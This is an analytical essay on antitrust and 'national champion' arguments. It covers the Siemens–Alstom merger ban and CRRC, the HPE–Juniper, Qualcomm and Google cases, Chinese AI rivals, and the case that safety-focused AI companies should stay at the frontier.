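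The worse actor in the argument for the merger was CRRC, which the Chinese state had created in 2015 by merging the country's two main train makers. Global Railway Review's *European Commission prohibits combination of Siemens and Alstom* (2019) reported that the two companies believed they could cope together with growing competition from outside Europe. CRRC was larger than both of them combined, but almost all of its sales were in China. In international markets the two European companies were three times its size, according to Bruegel's *Alstom Siemens merger and need European champions*. The argument therefore depended on whether CRRC would expand abroad.

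The European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the European Union, opened an in-depth investigation in July 2018 and blocked the deal on February 6, 2019. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on the proposed acquisition of Alstom by Siemens* (2019) that the Commission had approved more than 3,000 mergers and blocked seven in the previous ten years.

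### Drawing the market

A company's market share depends on which products and countries one counts. The European Commission's full decision, *Case M.8677* (2019), left China, Japan and South Korea out of the world market for fast trains because foreign suppliers could not enter them. CRRC's huge sales in China were therefore weak evidence of how it would do against foreign rivals. Siemens had also left out the three countries when it filed the merger, but later argued that they should count.

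The Commission was concerned about very-high-speed trains, which run at 300 kilometers an hour or more, and signalling, the equipment that keeps trains from colliding. It did not object to combining the companies' metro businesses or many of their ordinary train businesses, where other strong suppliers remained.

Siemens and Alstom together won between 80 and 90 percent of orders for very-high-speed trains from 2013 to 2018, in Europe and across the open part of the world market. The companies objected that railways buy such trains so seldom that one order can transform a company's share. This was a fair point, since in the slower high-speed class the Swiss company Stadler had gone from nothing to more than 20 percent of the world market with a single contract. The Commission therefore also calculated shares over the longer period from 2008 to 2018, counting only orders that several companies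 could compete for. The combined share was still between 60 and 70 percent.

In signalling, the clearest problem was the on-board equipment for the European Train Control System, a common standard that lets trains cross borders safely. Alstom had between 50 and 60 percent of the orders and Siemens between 10 and 20. Merger authorities measure concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares, so merging companies with shares *a* and *b* raises it by 2*ab*. At the middle of each range, this merger would have added 2 × 55 × 15 = 1,650 points. Under the guidelines of the time, an increase of 150 was enough to cause concern in a market this concentrated.

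### Would CRRC arrive in time?

The political argument for merging Siemens and Alstom was that CRRC was too serious a threat for either company to face alone. Their legal argument was that CRRC would soon be selling in Europe and would stop the merged company from raising prices there. But if the merger succeeded in keeping CRRC out, CRRC could not protect European railways from higher prices.

Under the merger rules, a newcomer counts only if its entry is likely, large enough to hold prices down, and soon enough, which normally means within two years. The companies asked for five to ten years because tenders are infrequent. The Commission answered that a railway keeps a train for 30 to 40 years, so a few uncompetitive tenders would burden it for decades. It also found no better evidence of Chinese entry within ten years than within five. Alstom had predicted Chinese entry during a 2010 merger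 review, and almost a decade later no Chinese company had sold a high-speed train in Europe.

Train makers, including CRRC itself, unanimously told the investigators that CRRC would need more than five years to become a credible bidder for fast trains in Europe. Railways estimated three to five years, but none had discussed buying such trains from CRRC in the previous ten years. Of the railways that answered, 85 percent had never let a company without earlier European sales of fast trains bid for a contract. CRRC had no fast train certified for European tracks and none running outside China, and it had recently failed to qualify to bid for HS2, a new British line. Japan's Hitachi, which Siemens and Alstom cited as a precedent, had entered the European market for fast trains only by buying an Italian manufacturer in 2015.

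### What the railways stood to lose

The Commission judged what would happen without the merger mainly from past tenders. When either company lost a contract for on-board signalling, the other usually won it. Eurostar, which moved from Alstom to Siemens in 2010, was the only railway that investigators found to have switched suppliers of fast trains. Most buyers of on-board signalling expected the merger to raise prices, and none expected it to lower them. The companies offered no substantiated evidence of savings.

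Siemens and Alstom could have saved the deal by selling enough of their overlapping businesses. In signalling, they offered a mix of assets, copies and licenses that would have left the buyer dependent on the merged company, according to the Commission's press release, which appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Mergers*. In very-high-speed trains, they offered either an Alstom train that could not reach 300 kilometers an hour or a license for Siemens' technology with so many restrictions that the buyer could hardly have used it to compete. Vestager said blocking the merger left Europe with "two rather than one global champions in rail infrastructure".

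### The manifesto and its critics

Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, called the decision an economic and political mistake that would serve China's interests, according to Railnews' *Alstom-Siemens merger decision is 'setback'* (2019). Thirteen days later he and Peter Altmaier, the German economy minister, published *A Franco-German Manifesto for a European industrial policy* (2019). They pointed out that only five of the world's 40 biggest companies were European and asked how companies could compete fairly with rivals heavily subsidized by their own governments.

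The ministers suggested that the Commission look further ahead when judging competition, and give more weight to global rivals and to state control and subsidies. They also proposed considering whether the Council, where national ministers sit, should be able to override the Commission's merger decisions "in well-defined cases". The idea came from German law, which gives the economy minister a similar power. An override would have moved the decision from Commission officials, who had collected more than 800,000 documents, to a body that included the governments supporting the deal.

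Competition economists answered quickly. Massimo Motta, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, helped write an open letter, *Europe needs more, not less, competition*, which more than 40 economists signed. The letter, which Competition Policy International (2019) also published, argued that if the merger made Siemens more competitive, railways would get better or cheaper trains and would be the first to welcome it. The railways strongly opposed it. Rey and Tirole objected to giving governments more say in *European Commission should keep politics out of competition decisions*. More than 90 competition lawyers and economists warned in another letter that companies valued the predictability of the existing system, the Law Gazette reported.

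Motta and the economist Martin Peitz argue that merger control prevents only one kind of champion. In Bruegel's summary, the rules stop a merger that would help a company sell more abroad if the gain is too small to make up for the harm to customers at home. Suppose a merged train maker earned an extra €600 million a year outside Europe while European railways paid it €500 million more. Its shareholders would gain more than the railways lost, so a government might reasonably want to approve the merger. But Siemens and Alstom had shown no such gain, and the railways, which taxpayers often support, would have paid for the merger.

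### The companies after 2019

Soon after the European Commission blocked its merger with Siemens, Alstom agreed to buy the rail business of Canada's Bombardier. The Commission cleared the purchase in July 2020 on the condition that Alstom give up a French factory and two train designs, which went to the Spanish manufacturer CAF, and Bombardier's share of a very-high-speed train developed with Hitachi. The purchase made Alstom the world's second-largest train maker after CRRC. The rules that the ministers had called obsolete therefore allowed a European champion once the buyer sold enough to protect competition.

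Growing larger did not immediately make Alstom stronger. In October 2023 it revealed that it had spent about €1.15 billion more than it took in over six months, and its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. One cause of the shortfall was a delayed British order inherited from Bombardier. Alstom lost €309 million in the financial year that ended in March 2024 and then raised €1 billion from shareholders. Siemens' smaller rail division earned a profit of about €1 billion on sales of €11.4 billion in its 2024 financial year. Alstom's troubles may reflect Bombardier's contracts more than the effects of mergers in general, but they are a reason to doubt that scale alone makes a company a champion.

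Siemens also won large orders abroad without Alstom. In 2022 it and two Egyptian builders signed a contract with Egypt for a 2,000-kilometer high-speed rail network. Siemens' share was worth €8.1 billion, including €2.7 billion for a first line agreed in 2021. In December 2021, Alstom and Hitachi beat Siemens to the contract for HS2's trains, the one big European tender that Vestager had mentioned.

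In Britain the case against the merger looks stronger now than it did in 2019. The *Hitachi/Thales decision* by Britain's competition authority records that the Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, later found the main-line signalling market was essentially limited to Siemens and Alstom. The regulator also expected renewal work to grow five- or sixfold. If the merger proposed in 2017 had been approved without conditions, Network Rail, which buys most of this equipment, would have had almost no alternative supplier just before its largest round of purchases.

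### CRRC in Europe

CRRC did come to Europe, though mostly not with the products that had worried the Commission:

| Year of bid or deal | Country | What CRRC offered or bought | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Austria | Four double-deck trains for the private operator Westbahn | Safety approval only in 2025 |
| 2020 | Portugal | 18 trains for the Porto metro | Delivered |
| 2020 | Germany | Vossloh's locomotive business | Purchase completed |
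| 2020 | Romania | Up to 37 electric trains, with a local partner | Won, then lost the award after rivals appealed |
| 2024 | Bulgaria | 20 electric trains and their maintenance | Withdrew during a subsidy investigation |
| 2025 | Portugal | 12 trainsets for the Lisbon metro, with a local partner | Commission found an unfair advantage from subsidies |

The Romanian case shows that the threat was real. CRRC won the tender only a year after the Commission's decision, and had already built a train for Romania when the award collapsed. Romania reran the tender and eventually chose Alstom. CRRC and its partner sued, and in 2025 the EU's top court sided with them, according to *EU Court takes CRRC's side in case with deliveries of trains* (Stolchnev and Yashchenko, 2025).

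These were ordinary trains, however, and the Commission had no concerns about that part of the merger because enough European suppliers made them. Its forecast about very-high-speed trains held up. CRRC's first such trains outside China began running in Indonesia in October 2023, under a contract that came from talks between governments, and through 2025 it had sold none in the EU. But the Commission's method could miss a newcomer that starts with metros, builds a record of European sales and reaches faster trains well after five years. Merging Siemens and Alstom would not obviously have stopped CRRC from taking that route, since its advantage in these tenders was price.

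### A rule aimed at the subsidy

In 2019 Vestager suggested dealing with unfair foreign competition through trade rules, investment screening and public purchasing. The EU later added a more direct tool, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023. Companies bidding for public contracts worth at least €250 million must report substantial support from governments outside the EU. If a subsidy distorts the tender, the Commission can bar the buyer from awarding the contract to the subsidized bidder.

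The first in-depth investigation of a tender under this regulation began in February 2024, when the Commission started to examine CRRC's bid for the Bulgarian trains, which was roughly half the price of the offer from Spain's Talgo. CRRC withdrew in March. *The comeback of the China Railway Rolling Stock Corporation and the FSR* (2024), a post on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, notes that five years earlier the Commission had not considered CRRC a credible bidder for fast trains. In Lisbon, CRRC's consortium made the lowest of four bids, €598.8 million, against a highest bid of €716 million. The Commission completed its investigation of the Lisbon bid and confirmed that subsidies had given the consortium an unfair advantage, according to RailTarget.

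Within Europe, the regulation did much of what the merger was supposed to do, and railways kept the choice between Siemens and Alstom. It also deals with the actual complaint, that the Chinese state paid part of the price of CRRC's trains. A larger European company would still have faced subsidized bids. If the EU had allowed the merger and then used the regulation to keep CRRC out, buyers of signalling and very-high-speed trains would have had the least protection, because they would have lost both the competition between Siemens and Alstom and the option of buying from CRRC.

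But the regulation has limits. It does nothing for European companies competing with CRRC in Asia, Africa or Latin America, where the advocates of a champion also wanted help. It can make trains more expensive, because the bidder it removes may be the cheapest. CRRC withdrew from the Bulgarian tender, so the Commission never ruled on whether its bid was unfair. Companies also do not have to report acquisitions as small as that of Vossloh's locomotive business.

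### The revised merger guidelines

The champion argument returned in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He wanted merger reviews to look further ahead and give more weight to innovation. Under his proposal, companies could defend a merger by showing that it would let them innovate more, but they would have to commit to levels of investment that officials could check afterwards, which made it more demanding than the 2019 manifesto. Draghi also wanted reviews to consider security and resilience, with specialists outside the competition department assessing them.

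The Commission published draft merger guidelines in 2026. Lawyers at Slaughter and May called them a recalibration rather than a revolution, but said they made "efficiencies", the claimed benefits of a merger, central to the assessment, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. The Commission adopted the final version on December 7, 2026, after pressure from Germany and France, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). The guidelines apply to mergers notified from January 1, 2027.

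The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) calls the new guidelines the biggest change to EU merger rules in about 20 years. The Commission will give more weight to innovation, investment and resilience, and will explain when growing larger through a merger may help competition. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission has also created an "Innovation Shield" for mergers it considers unproblematic and, for the first time, guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival to shut down a product in development. Ministers did not get the power to override decisions, because guidelines explain how the Commission applies merger law and cannot change who decides.

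The Commission says it will still block mergers that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense. Under the new guidelines, Siemens and Alstom could have relied more on arguments about scale and Europe's independence from Chinese suppliers. They would still have needed evidence of the benefits, which they did not supply in 2019. They would also have needed to address the effect on railways, which would have had to buy about three-quarters of their on-board signalling from one company.

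## Security arguments for American technology companies, 2018–2026

Siemens and Alstom cited a Chinese rival as a reason to let them merge. American technology companies have also cited China to defend mergers, and to keep antitrust courts from changing how they do business. They have made this argument to American officials and judges in three disputes since 2018. In two of them, defense or intelligence officials supported the company, as the Pentagon had once supported AT&T.

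### Qualcomm and the 5G standards

In early 2018 Broadcom, a chipmaker then headquartered in Singapore, was trying to buy Qualcomm for about $117 billion over its board's objections. Qualcomm makes the modem chips that connect phones to cellular networks, and it owns many of the patents that every phone maker needs. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research to raise profits. Rival companies were then negotiating the technical standards for 5G, the next generation of mobile networks, and the committee thought a weaker Qualcomm would leave China's Huawei with more influence over them. President Trump blocked the bid on March 12, even though Broadcom was moving its legal home to the United States.

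Trump's order protected Qualcomm from a takeover and had nothing to do with antitrust law, but its reasoning was easy to extend to antitrust cases. If Qualcomm's profits paid for research that gave the United States influence over the standards, then anything that cut those profits would help Huawei.

The FTC had already sued Qualcomm in January 2017. Qualcomm sold chips only to phone makers that had bought a license to its patents, a policy known as "no license, no chips", and it refused to license them to other chipmakers. A phone maker paid Qualcomm a percentage of each phone's price, regardless of who made its chip. Phone makers had little choice, because Qualcomm held more than 90 percent of the market for one kind of modem chip from 2006 to 2016 and at least 70 percent of the market for another from 2011 to 2016.

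The FTC called Qualcomm's patent royalty a hidden tax on rival chips. Suppose the patents are worth $5 a phone and Qualcomm charges $15. The phone maker pays the extra $10 whichever chip it uses, but only Qualcomm receives it. Qualcomm can therefore cut its chip price by up to $10 and still come out even, while a rival that matches the price loses money. In May 2019, after a ten-day trial, Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC. She ordered Qualcomm to license rival chipmakers and renegotiate its contracts around the world.

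That July the Justice Department sided with Qualcomm against the FTC. Its *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) argued to the appeals court that Koh had misapplied the law and that enforcing her order immediately could endanger national security. Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense in charge of buying weapons, swore that Qualcomm was the only supplier on some classified projects and that nobody could replace it in 5G in the short term. She called leadership in setting standards a "zero-sum game" that China would win if the United States stepped back. Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said his department used Qualcomm chips in systems that protect its facilities. He warned that foreign companies could make irreversible gains over the next two years, while engineers settled the more advanced 5G features.

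Both officials knew what their departments bought and why they trusted the supplier, but they knew less about how Koh's order would affect Qualcomm. Neither estimated how much revenue the company would lose or how much research it would cut as a result, although the whole argument depended on both figures. Lord also wrote that the Defense Department did not mind which American company led in 5G, but that "market realities" left only Qualcomm. The FTC argued that Qualcomm had helped create those realities by holding back rivals, including the American company Intel. The R Street Institute's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, a brief from a Washington think tank, argued that the country would do better in 5G and artificial intelligence by encouraging competition than by relying on a national champion.

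The FTC (2019) argued that Qualcomm's request to suspend Koh's order failed on every count, but in August three Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order's main parts (*Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, 2019). They thought Qualcomm had raised serious questions about her reading of the law and could not easily undo new contracts worldwide if it later won. In one sentence of a passage on the public interest, they noted that the Defense and Energy Departments saw the order as a threat to national security. They treated this as a sign that the government was divided, without saying whether they believed the claim.

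A different Ninth Circuit panel reversed Koh's decision a year later in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). The 56-page opinion never mentions national security. Judge Consuelo Callahan wrote that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its competitors, and in practice let them use its patents without paying. She reasoned that Qualcomm's royalty did not favor its own chips, because phone makers owed the same royalty whichever chip they chose. If the royalty was too high, that harmed Qualcomm's customers and was a matter for patent or contract law. She rejected the theory that Qualcomm could squeeze rivals by shifting its profit from chips to royalties, because the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against AT&T in 2009 and the FTC had not shown that Qualcomm sold chips below cost. She also noted that Intel and the Taiwanese company MediaTek had begun to compete successfully around 2015.

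The security officials therefore played a small part in delaying the remedy and no visible part in ending the case. *No License, No Chips, No Problem*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Callahan did not cite the Justice Department's brief, though she seemed to share its caution about using antitrust law in patent disputes.

Koh's main remedies never took effect, so nobody can say whether the country would have lost its place in 5G under them. Qualcomm remained a leading chipmaker, but Huawei still became one of the largest holders of 5G patents. American export controls, beginning in 2019, damaged Huawei's phone business by cutting it off from advanced chips and Google's software. Washington could have imposed those controls whatever happened to Qualcomm's licenses. Intel gave up on 5G phone modems in April 2019, on the day that Apple, its main customer, settled its own dispute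 with Qualcomm. Apple, one of Qualcomm's biggest customers, wanted to stop depending on it, so it bought Intel's modem business and in 2025 began selling a phone with its own modem, which gave the United States a second designer of 5G phone modems.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both make the wireless equipment and software that connect offices, hospitals and universities to the internet. HPE was second in the United States and Juniper third, behind Cisco, and the three had more than 70 percent of the market. Juniper had bought a start-up called Mist in 2019, and its share in North America rose from 1.7 percent that year to 10.7 percent in 2024. HPE ran an internal program called "Beat Mist" to train its staff to compete with Juniper.

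The Justice Department sued to block HPE's purchase of Juniper in January 2025 and settled in late June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE kept Juniper's wireless business but agreed to sell Instant On, a networking business aimed mainly at small firms, and to license the source code of some of Juniper's AI software to a competitor.

Supporters of HPE's merger with Juniper said that the United States needed a stronger company to compete with Huawei, which sells networking equipment in much of the world. Axios reported in July 2025 that intelligence officials had made this argument when pressing the Justice Department to settle. A larger HPE might win more foreign contracts, but Cisco was already a much larger American rival to Huawei abroad than Juniper was. In the United States, regulators had already barred most new Huawei equipment, so hospitals and universities did not need the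 merger to protect them from it. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, said that the merger would make the country depend on fewer suppliers.

The Antitrust Division had also proposed a settlement that would have kept much of any security benefit. In May 2025 its lawyers offered to allow the deal if HPE sold Juniper's office networking business, including Mist. HPE would have kept Juniper's business selling equipment to telephone companies and data centers, markets where Huawei also competes. HPE refused, saying the businesses overlapped too much to separate.

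Most of what is known about how the settlement came about emerged because twelve states and the District of Columbia joined the case and obtained documents and testimony. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) sets out their account, which, according to the judge, HPE and the government did not meaningfully contest. HPE hired three well-connected advisers in January 2025, including Mike Davis, who had greeted the lawsuit on X with "Amen". On May 21 another of them, Arthur Schwartz, went with HPE's chief operating officer to see the deputy director of the CIA and the Pentagon's head of policy. HPE also offered an "Invest in America" plan, promising to spend $70 billion in the country over five years and expand a Wisconsin factory, but these commitments would not have restored competition in wireless networking.

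Gail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division, objected strongly to putting such promises in a merger settlement. Her deputy, Roger Alford, testified that she told him Davis had threatened to destroy her job if she did not approve the deal. At a meeting on June 5, she rejected HPE's argument that a national champion would help national security. At the end, Alford shook everyone's hand and told each of them, "No more lobbyists." According to HPE, the division had wavered on whether it would accept a settlement without a large sale and was not taking the security benefits seriously. The company appealed to the attorney general's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle, and to Stanley Woodward, another senior official. Woodward reached a settlement with HPE within days.

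HPE wrote the first draft of a government document, as AT&T had done with the defense secretary's letter in 1953. The law requires the Justice Department to explain publicly how a settlement will affect competition, and HPE's chief operating officer sent Woodward a draft of that explanation on June 27. William Rinner, another of Slater's deputies, testified that the department changed nothing significant except to remove a promise about prices. Rinner was not hostile to security arguments in general, since he was one of the lawyers who signed the Justice Department's 2019 statement for Qualcomm. In July 2025 the department fired him and Alford for what it called insubordination. Alford said it was punishment for opposing the settlement. Slater left the department in February 2026.

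Judge Casey Pitts had to review the settlement under the Tunney Act, which Congress passed in 1974 after a suspicious merger settlement in the Nixon administration. The law requires companies to disclose their contacts with officials, and the judge must decide whether a settlement serves the public interest. The judge cannot decide whether the merger was lawful. Pitts found that HPE had failed to disclose its meetings with security officials and that the Justice Department had not listed all the alternatives it considered. Because the states had since made this information public, he did not think the violations required him to reject the settlement.

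A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement over HPE's $14 billion purchase of Juniper on August 12, 2026. He reasoned that the companies' fairly low market shares made the government's case risky, that the assets HPE gave up might help a competitor, and that the Justice Department might drop the lawsuit if he refused. He also wrote that there was "little doubt" the purchase might lessen competition, according to the Daily Journal's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval*. Rob Bonta called the result a settlement approved under duress in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* (2026). Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) doubted that the Tunney Act could still police such deals.

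The government may have had a weak case, since staff in the Antitrust Division had apparently advised against suing in 2024. That would be a reason to settle any merger case, but it has nothing to do with Huawei. When the Pentagon defended the merger of Boeing's and Lockheed's rocket businesses in 2006, it published its reasons and conceded the likely harm. HPE instead made its security case in private meetings that it failed to disclose. If HPE wanted an honest test of its claim, it had good reason to present the evidence at trial.

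### Google and the search remedy

Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion in 2021 alone to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, share search data and give up its investments in AI companies. Google replied that the plan would discourage it from investing in AI, and in an April 2025 blog post it cited the race with China.

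The government had by then dropped its demand that Google sell its stake in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had told the court that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's value, make it harder to raise money and give its larger competitors an advantage. The Justice Department withdrew the demand in March 2025, saying it could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing field, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Anthropic competes with Google's own Gemini models, so the department was protecting a smaller rival's funding rather than accepting the argument that America needs a big Google. It continued to demand the sale of Chrome.

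On September 2, 2025, Mehta ruled that Google could keep Chrome. He found that Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to enforce its illegal contracts, and he thought a sale would be messy and risky. He also gave weight to the arrival of AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose makers had more money and better technology than any earlier challenger in search. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or Gemini, though it may still pay for placement. It must also give qualified competitors part of its search index and some data on how people use its search engine. Both sides appealed.

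Google did better than the government wanted because Judge Mehta doubted that the remedy fitted the offense, a reason that would apply equally in a country with no foreign rival. Google's argument about the race with China made no visible difference. Mehta addressed the worry about "bad actors" by requiring any competitor that receives Google's data to meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. This rule does much less harm than leaving Google's data advantage untouched, though its value depends on whether the people who apply it can spot a careless or compromised recipient.

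### Two readings of the same history

None of these judges decided whether breaking up or restraining a large technology company helps China. Khan said in her 2024 speech that it does not, and most of the debate since then has been about older cases. Wu's comparison of computing and telecommunications with cars and aerospace covers the 1960s to the early 2000s. All four industries depended on new technology, received government support, had large economies of scale and fell into the hands of a few companies, but they faced very different amounts of antitrust action. Wu takes the growth rates from a study by the economist Dale Jorgenson and colleagues:

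| Industry | Main antitrust action | Growth per year, 1960–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and software | Suits against IBM, Microsoft and Intel | About 20–35% |
| Telecommunications and IT services | Breakup of AT&T | About 6–8% |
| Cars | Suits against General Motors (GM) over buses and locomotives, but not cars | 2.4% |
| Aerospace | Little; Boeing bought its main domestic rival | 1.2% |
| Whole economy | | 3.45% |

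Wu's mechanism is clearest in the car industry. In the late 1950s George Romney, who ran the small carmaker American Motors, told Congress that the industry had too little competition to keep its products modern. Ford and Chrysler waited for GM to set its prices and then copied them. Romney warned that foreign makers were ahead in small cars, though they had only 1 percent of the American market. The Justice Department drafted a 104-page complaint to separate Chevrolet from GM, which had 55 percent of the market, but never filed it. Japanese companies later took a large share of the market with the kind of car Romney had described.

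The growth figures support this plausible story less than they seem to. The speed of computer chips doubled every few years for decades, and no antitrust policy could have made cars or aircraft improve at that rate. Wu acknowledges this explanation and also suggests that AT&T and IBM may have had better managers. He adds that antitrust cases tend to concentrate on industries with high growth and profits. If so, growth may have led to the lawsuits as much as the reverse. Romney's own company is also an awkward example, because it was small and made compact cars but still ended up as part of Chrysler.

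Wu's comparison is better evidence against the claim that antitrust cripples an industry. The government spent thirteen years trying to break up IBM, and American companies still led the world in computing when the case ended. American carmakers, which faced foreign competition but no comparable lawsuit, lost ground.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that often defends large companies, draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. Its reply to Khan, *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*, argues that the Justice Department made RCA, the leading consumer electronics company of the 1950s, give away its patents, and that Japanese companies benefited most. It also argues that licensing the transistor helped Siemens and Ericsson, that the threat of a breakup made IBM timid, and that the breakup of AT&T let foreign companies take over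 the market for telephone equipment.

The same reasoning applies to Xerox, which once had the market for plain-paper copiers almost to itself. In 1975 it agreed to license its copier patents to settle an FTC case. Wu lists the decree among those that produced new inventions, but Canon, Ricoh and other Japanese companies were among the biggest winners. They sold the small, cheap copiers that Xerox had neglected, and Xerox's market share fell steeply. Whether the decree succeeded depends on how one weighs the better, cheaper machines American offices got against the business Xerox lost to foreign companies. Wu accepts that a foreign competitor can free-ride on a licensing order, and for a technology with military uses this could be a serious problem.

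The remedy need not have that effect, because a court can limit licenses to companies that pass a security review, as Mehta did with Google's data. RCA's decree made its patents free to American companies, which gave RCA a reason to sell licenses in Japan, where it could still charge for them. The rise of Japanese electronics also owed much to Japanese engineering and factories, so the patents can explain only part of it.

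ITIF tends to treat damage to a leading company as damage to the country. But IBM lost its dominance largely to Microsoft, Intel and other American companies. ITIF also denies that the Microsoft case helped Google, Amazon and Facebook, because all three already existed when an appeal court upheld the settlement in 2004. But the government had sued in 1998, and Wu claims that the lawsuit itself, and the oversight that followed, kept Microsoft from crushing companies that depended on the browser. The timing is consistent with his claim, though nobody knows what Microsoft would otherwise have done.

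ITIF's most persuasive argument is about research funding. It argues that the American government, with its large debts, cannot match China's subsidies, so private companies will have to pay for research. In 2021 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned companies combined. Training advanced AI models takes a lot of computing power, and a company with profits from another business can pay for it without persuading outside investors. This is a good reason to be careful about remedies that cut off investment in AI, but a weaker reason to let Google pay for exclusive placement on phones, since Google could spend that money on research instead.

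### Whose side is a large company on?

In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), law professor Ganesh Sitaraman questions whether the large companies are holding China back, pointing out that many of them were working there or trying to. Google had opened an AI center in Beijing and planned a censored search engine for China. Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government. Apple made its phones in China and had moved its Chinese users' cloud data there. China's policy of "civil-military fusion" requires companies and universities to share technology with the military, so a commercial project there may also serve the military.

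Sitaraman argues that if a few companies dominate and all of them want Chinese customers, Beijing can press each of them, and each has a reason to lobby Washington on China's behalf. If there are many companies, some will probably stay out of China because of cost, strategy or conviction. He considers the possibility that a monopolist could afford to ignore China while small companies with thin margins could not, but answers that the tech giants were in fact "desperate to integrate further". He also argues that concentration reduces innovation and leaves the government dependent on a few contractors.

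Some of Sitaraman's examples soon became outdated. Google told Congress in 2019 that it had ended the search project, and Washington has since restricted American investment in Chinese AI and exports of advanced chips. Those rules apply to companies of any size, whereas breaking up Google would not stop its successors from opening offices in Beijing. But his concern about lobbying has held up well. In 2025 Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, persuaded the Trump administration to let it resume selling its H20 chip to China. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He may have been right, but Nvidia also stood to earn billions of dollars, and its size gave him easy access to the president.

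### China's many AI companies

People who warn that antitrust would help China often assume that Chinese technology is a single opponent, with one large state-backed company in each field. That was a fair description of CRRC, but it does not fit Chinese AI. In 2017 the science ministry chose a "national team" of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech company iFlytek, and assigned each a field. DeepSeek, the company that most alarmed American investors seven years later, was not on the team.

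Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. In May 2024 it priced a new model so low that Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut their own prices within weeks, in some cases by more than 90 percent. In January 2025 it published R1, a model that reasoned step by step and did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Alibaba released a new model within days, and Baidu, which had kept its best models private, published some of them later that year. Three other young companies, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, were competing for the same customers.

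China has also used antitrust law against its own technology giants. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Three months later they blocked Tencent from merging the country's two largest video game streaming sites. The campaign had political motives and frightened investors, so it is not a model of good enforcement, but it did not prevent Alibaba and Tencent from becoming strong competitors in AI.

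DeepSeek's success is evidence that a country can challenge the American leaders without a protected champion, but not that size doesn't matter. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are enormous, and Liang's hedge fund had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect. He said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training on the output of OpenAI's models. If that is true, DeepSeek made up some of the distance by learning from the American leaders.

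Beijing's own policy is mixed. The government welcomed DeepSeek after R1 appeared, and in February 2025 President Xi invited Liang to a meeting with the heads of the country's largest private companies. In AI chips, where American export controls make foreign supplies unreliable, it relies much more heavily on Huawei. Even so, Chinese AI companies kept buying Nvidia's chips when they could, because Huawei's were harder to use.

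## The claim that a careful AI company should stay ahead

Like the defenders of Qualcomm and HPE, frontier AI companies warn about China, but they also warn that their own product could help people attack computer systems or make biological weapons, and that developers might lose control of it. Some conclude that careful companies should lead, because otherwise careless ones will. No company has explicitly asked for a monopoly, but several have asked for measures that would help them stay ahead. Events in 2026 tested the reasoning behind those requests.

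### What the companies ask for

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, explained its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that safety research needs an organization that can work with the largest models and still put safety first. Anthropic admitted that this could backfire if the research sped up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research, but began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

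*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave, calls the company's work "a calculated bet". Anthropic believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to less careful ones. This is the reckless competitor form of the protective monopoly argument with a weaker conclusion, that careful companies should be among the leaders but need not be the only ones.

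The bet looks worse if Anthropic's presence makes everyone go faster. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom gain from speed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, relays a critic's accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then pushed it without acknowledging a change of policy.

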